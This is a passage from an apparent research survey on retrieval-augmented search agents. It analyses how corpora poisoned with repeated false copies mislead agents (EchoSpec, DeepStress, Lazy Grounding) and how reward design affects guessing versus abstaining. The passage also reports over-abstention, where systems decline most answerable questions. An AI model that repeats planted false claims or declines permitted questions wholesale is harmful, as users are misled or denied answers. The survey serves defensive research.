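Both agents deferred to the copies less than half as often when they had retrieved the true source as when they had not. Exact-match training made the agent better at finding the source, but overall deference didn't fall because the trained agent deferred more often when it missed the source. If it had kept the untrained model's rate of 69.7% in those cases, its overall deference would have been about 58%. The increase is probably partly because the trained agent almost never declines to answer, so it repeats the copies when it has seen only them.

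With one copy, better searching was enough to lower overall deference from about 45% for the untrained model to 35% for the trained agent. The trained agent retrieved the source on 72% of these questions, compared with 53% for the untrained model.

*EchoSpec* infers that agents fail because they don't get the evidence, rather than because they weigh it badly. This explains only part of the failure, since agents still accepted misleading results about a third of the time when they had the source. The questions on which agents find the source may also be easier, which would exaggerate the benefit of finding it.

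In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers made Search-R1 search at least three times before answering and hid passages it had already seen. With eight copies of the false page, it retrieved the source on 29.5% of all 1,114 questions, up from 14.0%, but deference fell only from 64.4% to 55.5%. With one copy, deference halved, from 40.3% to 20.2%. More searching therefore helps much less against many false pages that agree than against a single one.

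How the agent uses its extra searches seems to matter. Another question asks who wrote a song by the performer of "The Story". The answer is Phil Hanseroth, but the copies named his brother Tim. Search-R1 used its second query to search for "Tim Hanseroth", found that he writes songs with the performer, Brandi Carlile, and took this as confirmation that he wrote the song. A search for the song would have returned the right name.

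Simply raising the limit on searches did almost nothing. When Search-R1 could make eight searches instead of four, it still stopped after about two.

### Altered corpora as training data

Ordinary training questions give an agent little reason to check a repeated claim, because claims that appear often in Wikipedia are usually true. To change this, the EchoSpec training method gives the agent several versions of the corpus for the same question.

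| Version of the corpus | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Extra paraphrases of the true source | The original answer |
| Copies of a false claim | The original answer |
| Copies of a true claim | The original answer |
| The true source rewritten to give a different answer | The new answer |
| The true source deleted | Decline to answer |

The true and false copies for a question are identical except for the answer, so an agent can't learn to recognise false claims by their style, and it can't just learn to distrust anything that appears often. It has to find the source to get both versions right.

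Training begins with imitation, because the untrained model rarely searches past the copies, which leaves reinforcement learning little to strengthen. The researchers had Qwen2.5-32B answer the training questions with a temporary note that listed the supporting articles in order. They needed the note because this model gives way on 63% of questions without it. They kept 3,582 trajectories that passed three checks:

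- The model retrieved the true source and gave the right answer, or searched at least three times and declined if the source was missing.
- The model didn't search for an article from the note until its title had appeared in the question or an earlier result.
- The reasoning never mentioned the note.

They then deleted the note and trained the smaller model to imitate what was left. The second check matters most because without it, the smaller model would learn to write queries containing names it has no way of knowing.

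The reinforcement learning stage gives a right answer a reward of 1 if the agent retrieved the true source and 0.25 if it didn't. A small penalty for wrong answers is there mainly to teach the agent when to decline. The agent also gets a bonus for reaching evidence, whatever it answers:

$$0.3\left(\mathbb{I}[\text{retrieved the true source}] + 0.5 \times \frac{\text{linking articles retrieved}}{\text{linking articles needed}}\right).$$

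On the Flannery question, the Hearst page is the true source and the Flannery page is the only linking article. The rewards would be:

| What the agent retrieved | Answer | Answer reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pages | 1887 | 1 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| The Flannery page and copies giving 1887 | 1887 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Both pages and copies giving 1890 | 1890 | −0.1 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
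| Only copies giving 1890 | 1890 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

An outcome reward would give the same score to both of the first two rows, and would also score the last two the same as each other. Under the rule used here, an agent that copies a true claim without checking it gets a much lower score than one that finds the source.

### What the altered corpora achieved

With eight false copies, deference fell from 58.8% to 28.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 62.5% to 30.4% for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 70.0% to 30.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. Seven released search agents, including Search-R1, ReSearch and R1-Searcher, had deference between 58.6% and 72.9%. The trained 7B agent had similar deference with two retrievers it hadn't trained with, at 29.4% and 25.1%.

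Although the agents' deference was low, they usually failed to find the true source. With eight copies present, the 7B and 8B agents retrieved it on only 26–27% of all questions, up from 7% and 11% before training. The copies still did a lot of harm, reducing the 7B agent's accuracy from 27.3% on the original corpus to 16.7%. Search-R1's accuracy fell further, from 26.3% to 6.8%, so the training preserved much more of the agent's accuracy.

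Deference also differed greatly between the two halves of the test, which the average doesn't show. Qwen3-32B, which had written the training copies, wrote the copies for the first half. Phi-4, from a different model family, wrote those for the second. The 7B agent's deference was 19.0% on the first half and 38.8% on the second. An untrained model showed only a small difference (57.1% and 60.5%), so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap. Most of the gap came from questions on which the agent missed the source, where deference was 31.9% with Qwen3-32B's copies and 57.0% with Phi-4's. The agent had probably learned something about the wording of the training copies, despite the precautions. For copies from an unknown writer, 39% is the more realistic estimate.

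The ablations show which parts of the method mattered. All results are for the 7B model with eight false copies, and some come from a single run.

| Version | Deference | Source retrieved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 69.4% | 9.4% | 5.2% |
| Imitation only | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% |
| Full method | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% |
| Full method without the bonus | 29.1% | 26.2% | 15.8% |
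| With trajectories from a 7B teacher | 51.5% | 23.5% | 11.4% |
| With a 7B teacher and no bonus | 56.0% | 20.5% | 9.0% |

Most of the improvement in finding the source came from imitation, and most of the drop in deference came from the reinforcement learning that followed. Neither stage was enough alone. The bonus for reaching evidence made no visible difference with the 32B teacher. With the 7B teacher, it lowered deference by 4.5 points, about as much as the variation between runs of the full method.

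The choice of teacher mattered far more. The agent that learned from 7B trajectories found the source almost as often as the full version but followed the copies nearly twice as often. This fits the forced-search experiment, where an agent could also find the source at a similar rate and still follow the copies.

The trained agent also kept using claims it hadn't checked. With eight copies of the true answer, it answered about 44% of questions correctly but retrieved the source on only 31%. So at least 12% of its answers were right without the source, and most of these probably came from the copies.

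Filtering the results after retrieval is an alternative to training. TrustRAG, which removes clusters of similar passages, lowered the untrained 7B model's deference to 22.8%, below that of the trained agent. But removing the copies doesn't bring back the source they displaced, and accuracy reached only 9.4%. The filter also removed helpful passages, cutting accuracy from about 47% to 23% when there were eight copies of the true answer. Using the filter with the trained agent gave 19.0% accuracy and 12.8% deference, less deference than with either method alone, so the two methods complement each other.

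### True statements that answer a different question

An agent can also go wrong when every page it reads is true. In one *EchoSpec* example, AutoRefine and R1-Searcher searched the unaltered 2018 Wikipedia to find where the composer of "A House Is Not a Motel" died. Both identified him as Arthur Lee, of the rock band Love. They then searched for where Arthur Lee died, retrieved a page about a British politician of the same name, and answered "Avening, Gloucestershire" instead of Memphis, where the musician died.

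Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, tested this kind of error systematically. For each benchmark question, they wrote a closely related question with a different answer, such as the number of albums Mercedes Sosa released from 2001 to 2009 instead of from 2000 to 2009. They then added pages answering the related question to the agent's search results and asked the agent the original question. They used a simulated search tool and published nothing on the web.

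They tested three models on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks: Tongyi DeepResearch, an open 30-billion-parameter agent, GPT-5 mini, and Gemini 3 Flash. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points across the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The largest fall was 17.3 points, from 69.3% to 52.0%, for Tongyi DeepResearch on xbench. It gave the related question's answer 27% of the time on that benchmark.

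The losses differed sharply between models. Averaged over the four benchmarks, Tongyi DeepResearch lost 8.9 points and GPT-5 mini 8.5, while Gemini 3 Flash lost only 0.3. Gemini's figure includes a gain of 9.3 points on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents, where the model sometimes used the extra pages as clues. On xbench, the added pages appeared in every run for both Tongyi and Gemini, but Tongyi opened at least one in 74 runs out of 100 and Gemini in 2. Some of Gemini's resistance therefore came from not opening the pages, and we don't know how well it would have done if it had read them.

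Repetition also mattered in an experiment where Tongyi DeepResearch saw either ten pages giving the same wrong answer or ten pages drawn from several related questions with different answers. The reported rates imply that it got 72 questions right in each condition before the pages were added. Its accuracy fell to 49.5% with the repeated answer but stayed at 73.0% with the varied ones.

An agent can notice the mismatch and still give a wrong answer. When asked for a chemical compound's identification number, Tongyi DeepResearch retrieved 325.8 and correctly recognised it as a molecular weight. It then searched for a compound with that weight and returned that compound's identification number, which was also wrong.

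Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to keep the question's conditions fixed and to state what each piece of evidence supports before using it. The share of answers taken from the related question fell from 20.7% to 14.3%, but accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so many of the avoided errors were replaced by other errors.

Three people checked a sample of 40 added pages. They confirmed that none of the new answers fitted the original question, but could verify only 34 as correct answers to the related one. The test didn't include a version of any agent from before its training, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning contributed to the problem.

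### Irrelevant, false and untrustworthy pages

In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) separated three faults in search results that usually occur together. They replaced the search engine with a language model that writes one page for each query, and varied whether the page looked trustworthy, was relevant, or was true, changing one property at a time. They asked each system 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus.

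The twelve systems were GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini at three levels of reasoning effort each, Search-R1, AutoRefine, ASearcher, SpiqaDR, and DR-Tulu with and without its reasoning. On average across the three faults, they answered 66% of questions correctly when every page was good and 30% when every page had one of the faults.

Search-R1 scored 78–80% whether the pages came from plausible sources or from domains known for misinformation. Ignoring the source didn't lower its score in this test because the untrustworthy pages were otherwise true, but on the live web a reader would want the agent to look for a better source. ASearcher's scores also barely changed, but it answered only 17% of questions correctly with good pages, so its scores had little room to fall.

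When every page was irrelevant, Search-R1's rate of wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79.2%. The GPT-5 systems more often declined to answer or kept searching until they ran out of tool calls.

False pages, which seem to answer the question, were harder to reject than irrelevant ones. SpiqaDR declined to answer 38.0% of questions when the pages were irrelevant but only 15.2% when they were false. DR-Tulu gave wrong answers to 33.8% of questions when the pages were irrelevant and 59.1% when they were false.

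An agent can answer correctly in this test without recognizing that the pages are false. With only false pages available, GPT-5 mini at medium effort still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, while scores on BrowseComp-Plus fell almost to zero. The systems could also answer many HotpotQA questions without searching, so they were probably recalling the answers.

The DeepStress test with half true and half false pages seems more informative, but it is easier than *EchoSpec*'s in one important way. Its false pages weren't written to agree with each other, while its true pages shared the same evidence. An agent could therefore do well by searching several times and choosing the most common answer, a strategy that gives the false answer in *EchoSpec*.

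Rousseau and colleagues attribute the weaker agents' failures partly to narrow reinforcement learning rewards. Their comparison can't establish this, because it doesn't include the models these agents started from, and the GPT-5 systems differ from the others in much more than their rewards. In a check of 50 pages, human annotators judged supposedly true pages 69 times and found factual errors 13 times.

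### When the wrong answer is already in the conversation

A false claim can also come from the agent itself. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) asked models questions from BrowseComp-Plus without giving them any documents and recorded their wrong answers. They then put each model's wrong answer back into the conversation and tested whether the model could correct it.

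In one experiment without searching, the researchers gave four open models passages that contained the right answer, with and without the earlier error. The table shows how the error changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Error given earlier as a confident answer | User insists the error is right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.0 | −12.6 |
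| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | −16.1 | −32.9 |

Three of the four models mostly corrected a confident earlier answer once they had the evidence. The drop under user pressure is harder to interpret because that condition changes the speaker, changes the wording, and asks the model to confirm the claim. When gpt-oss stopped giving a correct answer under user pressure, it declined to answer more often than it repeated the false claim.

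The researchers then had Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search for the evidence themselves. Adding the earlier error, worded as a guess, raised the share of answers that repeated it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Accuracy fell from 29% to 26% for Qwen3.5 but rose from 13% to 19% for Nemotron, so the repeated errors mostly replaced other wrong answers.

These agents failed at different stages. Of the ten Qwen3.5 runs that repeated the error, eight had the page with the right answer in their results, but only three opened it. None of Nemotron's 21 runs had the page in their results. When each search returned 20 results instead of five, the average share of pages containing the right answer that agents retrieved rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy changed by only 0.5 points (95% interval −5.0 to 6.0).

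In a smaller test with 25 or 26 questions per agent, the researchers put the right page at the top of the first results. The agents still opened a page with the deciding evidence in just 36% to 46% of runs. When the researchers placed the deciding passage directly in the agent's input, accuracy was 51.0 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points higher for Nemotron than with an uninformative passage.

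Even then, Nemotron used up its search budget and returned no answer in 19 of 51 runs. *EchoSpec*'s agents see whole passages in their search results, so once they retrieve the source, they have it in view and can't fail by leaving a page unopened. For agents that see only titles and previews, a high retrieval rate would overstate how much evidence they have read.

Pagadala and colleagues tested finished models and didn't compare any of them before and after reinforcement learning. Their results help a developer find which part of a system is failing, but don't connect that failure to the training.

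### Training an agent to refute its own answers

Searching for "Tim Hanseroth" looks for support for an answer instead of trying to disprove it. Dou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FALCA*, trained an agent to look for evidence against its own answers. A searching model proposes candidate answers, and at intervals the program passes each candidate to a falsifier, a separate copy of the model that works in a fresh context and searches for evidence against the candidate. The falsifier returns a verdict of reject, survive or uncertain, along with the conditions the candidate fails, the conditions the falsifier couldn't check, and suggested queries. The searching model then revises its notes and continues.

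In one printed run, the searching model settled on Alibaba. The falsifier found that Alibaba's listing year and its finance chief's background and appointment date didn't fit the question. The searching model then dropped Alibaba, tried the data-centre company VNET, checked the remaining conditions, and gave VNET as its answer, which was correct.

The agent is built on Qwen3.5-4B. It first learned to imitate trajectories that followed this procedure and ended in a correct, well-supported answer. Reinforcement learning then combined three rewards: one for the final answer, one for each stage of the search that reached a needed intermediate fact, and one for each turn. A language model rated every turn harmful, neutral, useful or critical, for a reward of 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. Turns that disproved an unsupported candidate or resolved a conflict could earn credit even if the final answer was wrong.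 Neutral turns could too, because none of the three rewards is ever negative.

| Version of the 4B agent | Average score on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary search | 51.8 |
| Untrained, with falsifiers | 55.5 |
| Imitation only, with falsifiers | 60.5 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on final answers | 60.1 |
| Full method | 64.7 |
| Full method without falsifiers | 52.8 |

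Adding falsifiers to the untrained model raised its score by 3.7 points, but more than half of this gain came from WideSearch, where the task is to collect a large set of facts rather than choose between candidates. The score on GAIA fell by 2.9 points. Training contributed more than adding falsifiers, but reinforcement learning improved on imitation only when the agent received credit for its stages and turns as well as its final answer. This agrees with the earlier finding that a final score is a poor guide to which search was useful.

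Dou and colleagues take the drop to 52.8 as evidence that the falsifiers are the most important part. The drop may overstate their value if the searching model had learned to depend on their reports, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the model was retrained without them.

None of the five benchmarks includes added false pages, so these scores show that trying to refute candidates helps on hard questions, but not that it protects the agent from repeated false claims. The falsifiers use the same model and search tools as the searching model, so if copies of a false claim fill the searching model's top results, they could fill the falsifiers' results too. A falsifier that finds eight pages in agreement may not reject the candidate. Running FALCA on *EchoSpec*'s corpora would test this directly.

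## Teaching the agent to decline when evidence is missing

When the corpus doesn't contain the answer, the agent should abstain or say that it doesn't have enough evidence. Training on final answers gives it no reason to do so.

### Why exact match favours a guess

An exact-match reward is 0 for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

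Suppose that in five attempts at a question, the agent abstains twice, guesses wrongly twice and guesses correctly once. GRPO gives the correct guess an advantage of +2 and each of the other four attempts −0.5, so training makes abstaining less likely. No reward offsets this effect, because the usual training questions all have answers and abstaining never earns a reward.

### How much abstention disappears

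To measure how training affects abstention, *EchoSpec* hid the passages that state each question's answer, then queried the search engine repeatedly to confirm that none remained. The prompt allowed the agent to abstain. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions before training. After 100 steps of Search-R1's exact-match training, it abstained on 3–14%, depending on the run.

Much of what the model lost was a general tendency to decline questions rather than an ability to detect missing evidence. The models abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was deleted than when it was intact. That tendency was still somewhat useful, because Qwen2.5-7B answered fewer than a fifth of the questions correctly even with the intact corpus.

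The prompt also affects how often an agent abstains. The released Search-R1 agent abstained on 0.2% of the deleted-evidence questions with its own prompt, which doesn't mention abstaining, and on 36.6% with a prompt that does. An agent trained on exact match with the second prompt abstained on only 1.4%. One likely reason for the difference is that Search-R1 wasn't given the option to abstain during training, so it never learned to avoid abstaining.

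Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, found a similar drop in how often ReSearch declines to answer. They gave 80 multi-hop questions to ReSearch and its starting model, telling each to write "I don't know" if it couldn't find the answer. The starting model did so on 15 questions and ReSearch on about three. Training raised accuracy from 41% to 51%, but raised precision, the share of attempted answers that were right, only from 51% to 53%.

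### The hallucination tax

The first systematic evidence that reinforcement finetuning can make models decline less often came from mathematics. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with PPO on competition problems and tested them on problems with no answer, such as ones missing a necessary number. All four declined less often after training, a loss that Shi and colleagues call the hallucination tax. On one set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the time before training and 8% after.

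Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining those. The share of unanswerable problems it declined rose from 8% to 85%, while its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 90% to 85%. The same model declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9% after ordinary training. They conclude that it had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But all of their answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that declined nearly every factual question, answerable or not, would have scored the same.

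Later work on search agents supports the finding of a loss, but the remedy has been less reliable. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) added unanswerable questions to search training for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When 10% of the training questions were unanswerable, the agent declined 6% of test questions. At 30%, it declined 52%, and accuracy fell to 30.5%, from 47.2% when training included no unanswerable questions.

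Another experiment started from a model that had been trained to imitate a stronger model's searches. Even with 30% unanswerable questions, the resulting agent declined less than 2% of the time. The imitation-trained model had never declined a test question, so it probably declined too rarely during reinforcement learning for the reward to strengthen that behavior.

### Charging for wrong answers

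A more direct remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. If the agent's answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - \lambda(1-p) = p(1+\lambda) - \lambda.$$

This is above 0 when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

| λ | Answer if the chance of being right is above | Average reward for an answer that is right 40% of the time |
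|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.6 = +0.25 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.4 − 1 × 0.6 = −0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = −1.40 |

With λ = 3, one wrong answer cancels out three right ones, so the agent should answer only when it is fairly sure.

Developers can get the same rule by keeping the reward for wrong answers at 0 and giving a fixed reward $r$ for abstaining. The agent should then answer when $p > r$. For example, $r = 0.2$ is equivalent to λ = 0.25.

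*EchoSpec* uses a λ of only 0.1, which puts the threshold at 9%. But a right answer earns 0.25 if the agent hasn't retrieved the true source, which raises the threshold to 0.1 / 0.35, or about 29%. The bonus for reaching evidence doesn't change either threshold, because the agent gets it whether it answers or abstains.

### How GRPO removes the penalty's size

Standard GRPO makes this reward largely ineffective because it divides by the standard deviation, the same problem as with the search penalties described earlier. Suppose the agent abstains in two of five attempts and answers wrongly in three. The rewards are 0, 0, −λ, −λ, −λ, with a mean of −0.6λ and a standard deviation of about 0.49λ. Each abstention has an advantage of 0.6λ / 0.49λ, or +1.22, and each wrong answer has −0.4λ / 0.49λ, or −0.82. The λ cancels, so a penalty of 0.1 encourages abstaining as strongly as a penalty of 3.

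This can push the agent in the wrong direction. If λ is 0.1 and the agent gets a question right 20% of the time when it answers, it should answer, because 20% is above the 9% threshold. But if it abstains in two of five attempts, the other three are all wrong 51% of the time (0.8³), and each abstention then gets an advantage of +1.22. Averaged over all possible outcomes of those three attempts, an abstention's advantage is about +0.40, so training makes abstaining more likely.

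*EchoSpec* solves this by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In the group with two abstentions and three wrong answers, the advantages become +0.6λ and −0.4λ. With a λ of 0.1 they are only +0.06 and −0.04, while a λ of 3 gives +1.8 and −1.2. For the question that the agent gets right 20% of the time, the average advantage of abstaining is now −0.07, so training correctly favours answering.

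Under standard GRPO with a λ of 0.1, abstention on answerable questions rose to 61–79% within 50 steps. Lee and colleagues also left out the division when they trained SARL.

### What EchoSpec's agents learned

Without the division, a larger λ did lead to more abstention. In runs without the imitation stage, raising λ from 0 to 0.2 increased abstention on deleted-evidence questions from 31.3% to 44.9% and lowered accuracy on the original corpus from 24.7% to 20.9%.

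The 31.3% at λ = 0 is far above the 1.4% after exact-match training. Most of this recovery probably comes from the questions with deleted evidence in *EchoSpec*'s training, where abstaining earns a reward of 1. The penalty for wrong answers adds to the recovery.

The trained agents' ability to detect missing evidence depends on the model. The Llama-3.1-8B agent abstained on 52.5% of questions with the evidence deleted and 25.0% with it intact. The Qwen2.5-7B agent abstained on 37.6% and 27.8%, a gap of about 10 points, which is only slightly larger than the 6-point gap for Search-R1 with the abstention prompt.

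One deleted fact was the childhood nickname that American football player Colin Kaepernick preferred. The exact-match agent made up a nickname, while the EchoSpec agent tried three different queries, found nothing and abstained.

On the seven usual question sets, the 7B agent answered about 74% of questions. Its precision was 47.1%, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1, but its overall accuracy was 3.5 points lower. Search-R1 was right on 22% of the questions that the EchoSpec agent declined. By the formula above, declining those questions is better than answering them only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.22 / 0.78, or about 0.28, times the value of a right one.

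### Tying the reward to the model's ability

Zhang and colleagues propose AWA-RL, which pays more for abstaining on questions that the model usually gets wrong. They first estimate the success rate $p$ for each training question, using a version of the model that doesn't abstain. The basic reward for abstaining is then

$$1 - \max(p,\,0.05)^{\gamma}.$$

They call γ the courage factor. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a lower value makes abstaining less attractive.

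| Success rate | Abstention reward, γ = 1 | Better choice | Abstention reward, γ = 0.2 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | Answer | 0.02 | Answer |
| 40% | 0.60 | Abstain | 0.17 | Answer |
| 5% | 0.95 | Abstain | 0.45 | Abstain |

A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, so the break-even success rate is 50% with γ = 1 and about 25% with γ = 0.2.

The program also compares how often the agent abstains in each batch with how often it should, given the success rates. If the agent abstains too often, the reward for abstaining falls, to as low as −1. If it abstains too rarely, the reward rises.

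This correction may matter more than the success rates. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and gave a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining, the agent declined 99.9% of questions. They attribute this to the fixed reward, which doesn't account for how hard each question is. A simpler explanation is that their training also divides rewards by each group's standard deviation, so when every attempted answer in a group is wrong, a reward of 0.05 encourages abstaining as much as 0.5 would. AWA-RL can escape this problem because a negative reward discourages abstaining. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a fixed reward without the division.

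The next table shows results for agents first trained by imitation, averaged over 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The last three columns apply the λ reward to the published results to show which agent is best for a given penalty for errors.

| Abstention reward | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, λ = 0.25 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
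| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 0.44 | 0.12 | −0.76 |
| Fixed, 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 0.42 | 0.22 | −0.33 |
| Fixed, 0.8 | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 0.46 | 0.25 | −0.31 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 0.42 | 0.30 | −0.02 |

With γ = 0.2, AWA-RL lowered the share of right answers by 2.3 points and the share of wrong answers by 15.7 points. It made about as many errors as the agent with a fixed reward of 0.2, but its share of right answers was 4 points higher. Its advantage disappears when errors are penalized heavily. At λ = 3, the fixed reward of 0.8 does best, but it barely beats declining every question, which scores 0.

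Zhang and colleagues instead rank the agents by RA-F1, the harmonic mean of precision and accuracy. AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 raised RA-F1 from 0.556 to 0.585. They report this gain as both 2.9% and 5.2%, apparently because the first figure is in percentage points and the second is relative.

The agent declined 34% of questions on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where ordinary training gave 59% accuracy, but only 14% on MuSiQue, where ordinary training gave 39%. So it didn't simply decline more often where it was more likely to be wrong. Accuracy fell by 8 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and rose slightly on the other two datasets.

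*EchoSpec* tested the released AWA-RL agent and found almost no abstention. With a limit of four searches, the agent never explicitly declined on the deleted-evidence questions in one half of the test. In 60% of those attempts, it still tried to search a fifth time, so it may have run out of searches before it could decline. But doubling the limit raised abstention only to about 0.5%. Some refusals may also have gone uncounted, because the paper's examples of phrases that count as declining don't include "not enough information", the phrase AWA-RL's prompt uses. Until someone resolves the discrepancy between this test and AWA-RL's results, those results need independent confirmation.

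The two methods also differ on when an agent should decline. AWA-RL's success rate includes right answers from memory, so the method discourages abstaining on a question that the model usually remembers, even if the search finds nothing. In *EchoSpec*, an agent that gives the right answer from memory after the researchers delete the evidence still gets −λ. That rule is better for users who need to check the source, but users who don't will miss out on correct answers.

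### When the agent declines too often

A system can have a high abstention rate on questions whose evidence has been deleted simply because it abstains on most questions. *EchoSpec* tested MADAM-RAG, in which copies of a model debate the retrieved documents, and found that it abstained on 84% of questions with deleted evidence and 76% of questions with intact evidence. Researchers therefore need to report both rates, along with accuracy.

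Liu and colleagues saw over-abstention develop during training. They gave a 3B agent a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know" whenever no attempt in the group was right. The agent began to decline hard questions instead of learning to solve them, which held back its accuracy.

BAPO, their solution, mostly withholds this reward until validation accuracy stops improving. It then applies the reward only when the agent's attempts produce few different answers, which suggests that the agent has stopped exploring. They report an average gain of 15.8 points on a reliability score, but this score simplifies to

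$$\text{accuracy} \times (1 + \text{share of questions declined}),$$

so an agent with 50% accuracy scores 0.50 if it never declines and 0.60 if it declines 20% of questions.

### Why missing answers under F1 aren't caution

In the collapse under token F1, the agent stopped answering many questions, even though a guess could never earn less than a missing answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agent skips critical decisions to minimise risk, but guessing carried no risk under this reward and was the better policy.

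A cautious agent would also have skipped the questions it was most likely to get wrong, which should have raised its accuracy on the questions it answered. That accuracy stayed roughly level, so the collapse looks like a failure of training rather than learned caution. The reward determines which policy is best, but training relies on noisy estimates from a limited number of rollouts and can produce a worse one. The agent may have learned not to answer questions it nearly always got wrong, and then stopped answering others too, but nobody has tested this explanation.

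The F1+ reward stops the collapse but doesn't teach the agent to abstain. An agent that writes "not enough information" in its answer block avoids the penalty for a missing answer but scores only 0, so guessing is still at least as good. To discourage both guessing and unfinished attempts, a developer could give 0 for an explicit refusal, −λ for a wrong answer and a larger penalty for no answer.
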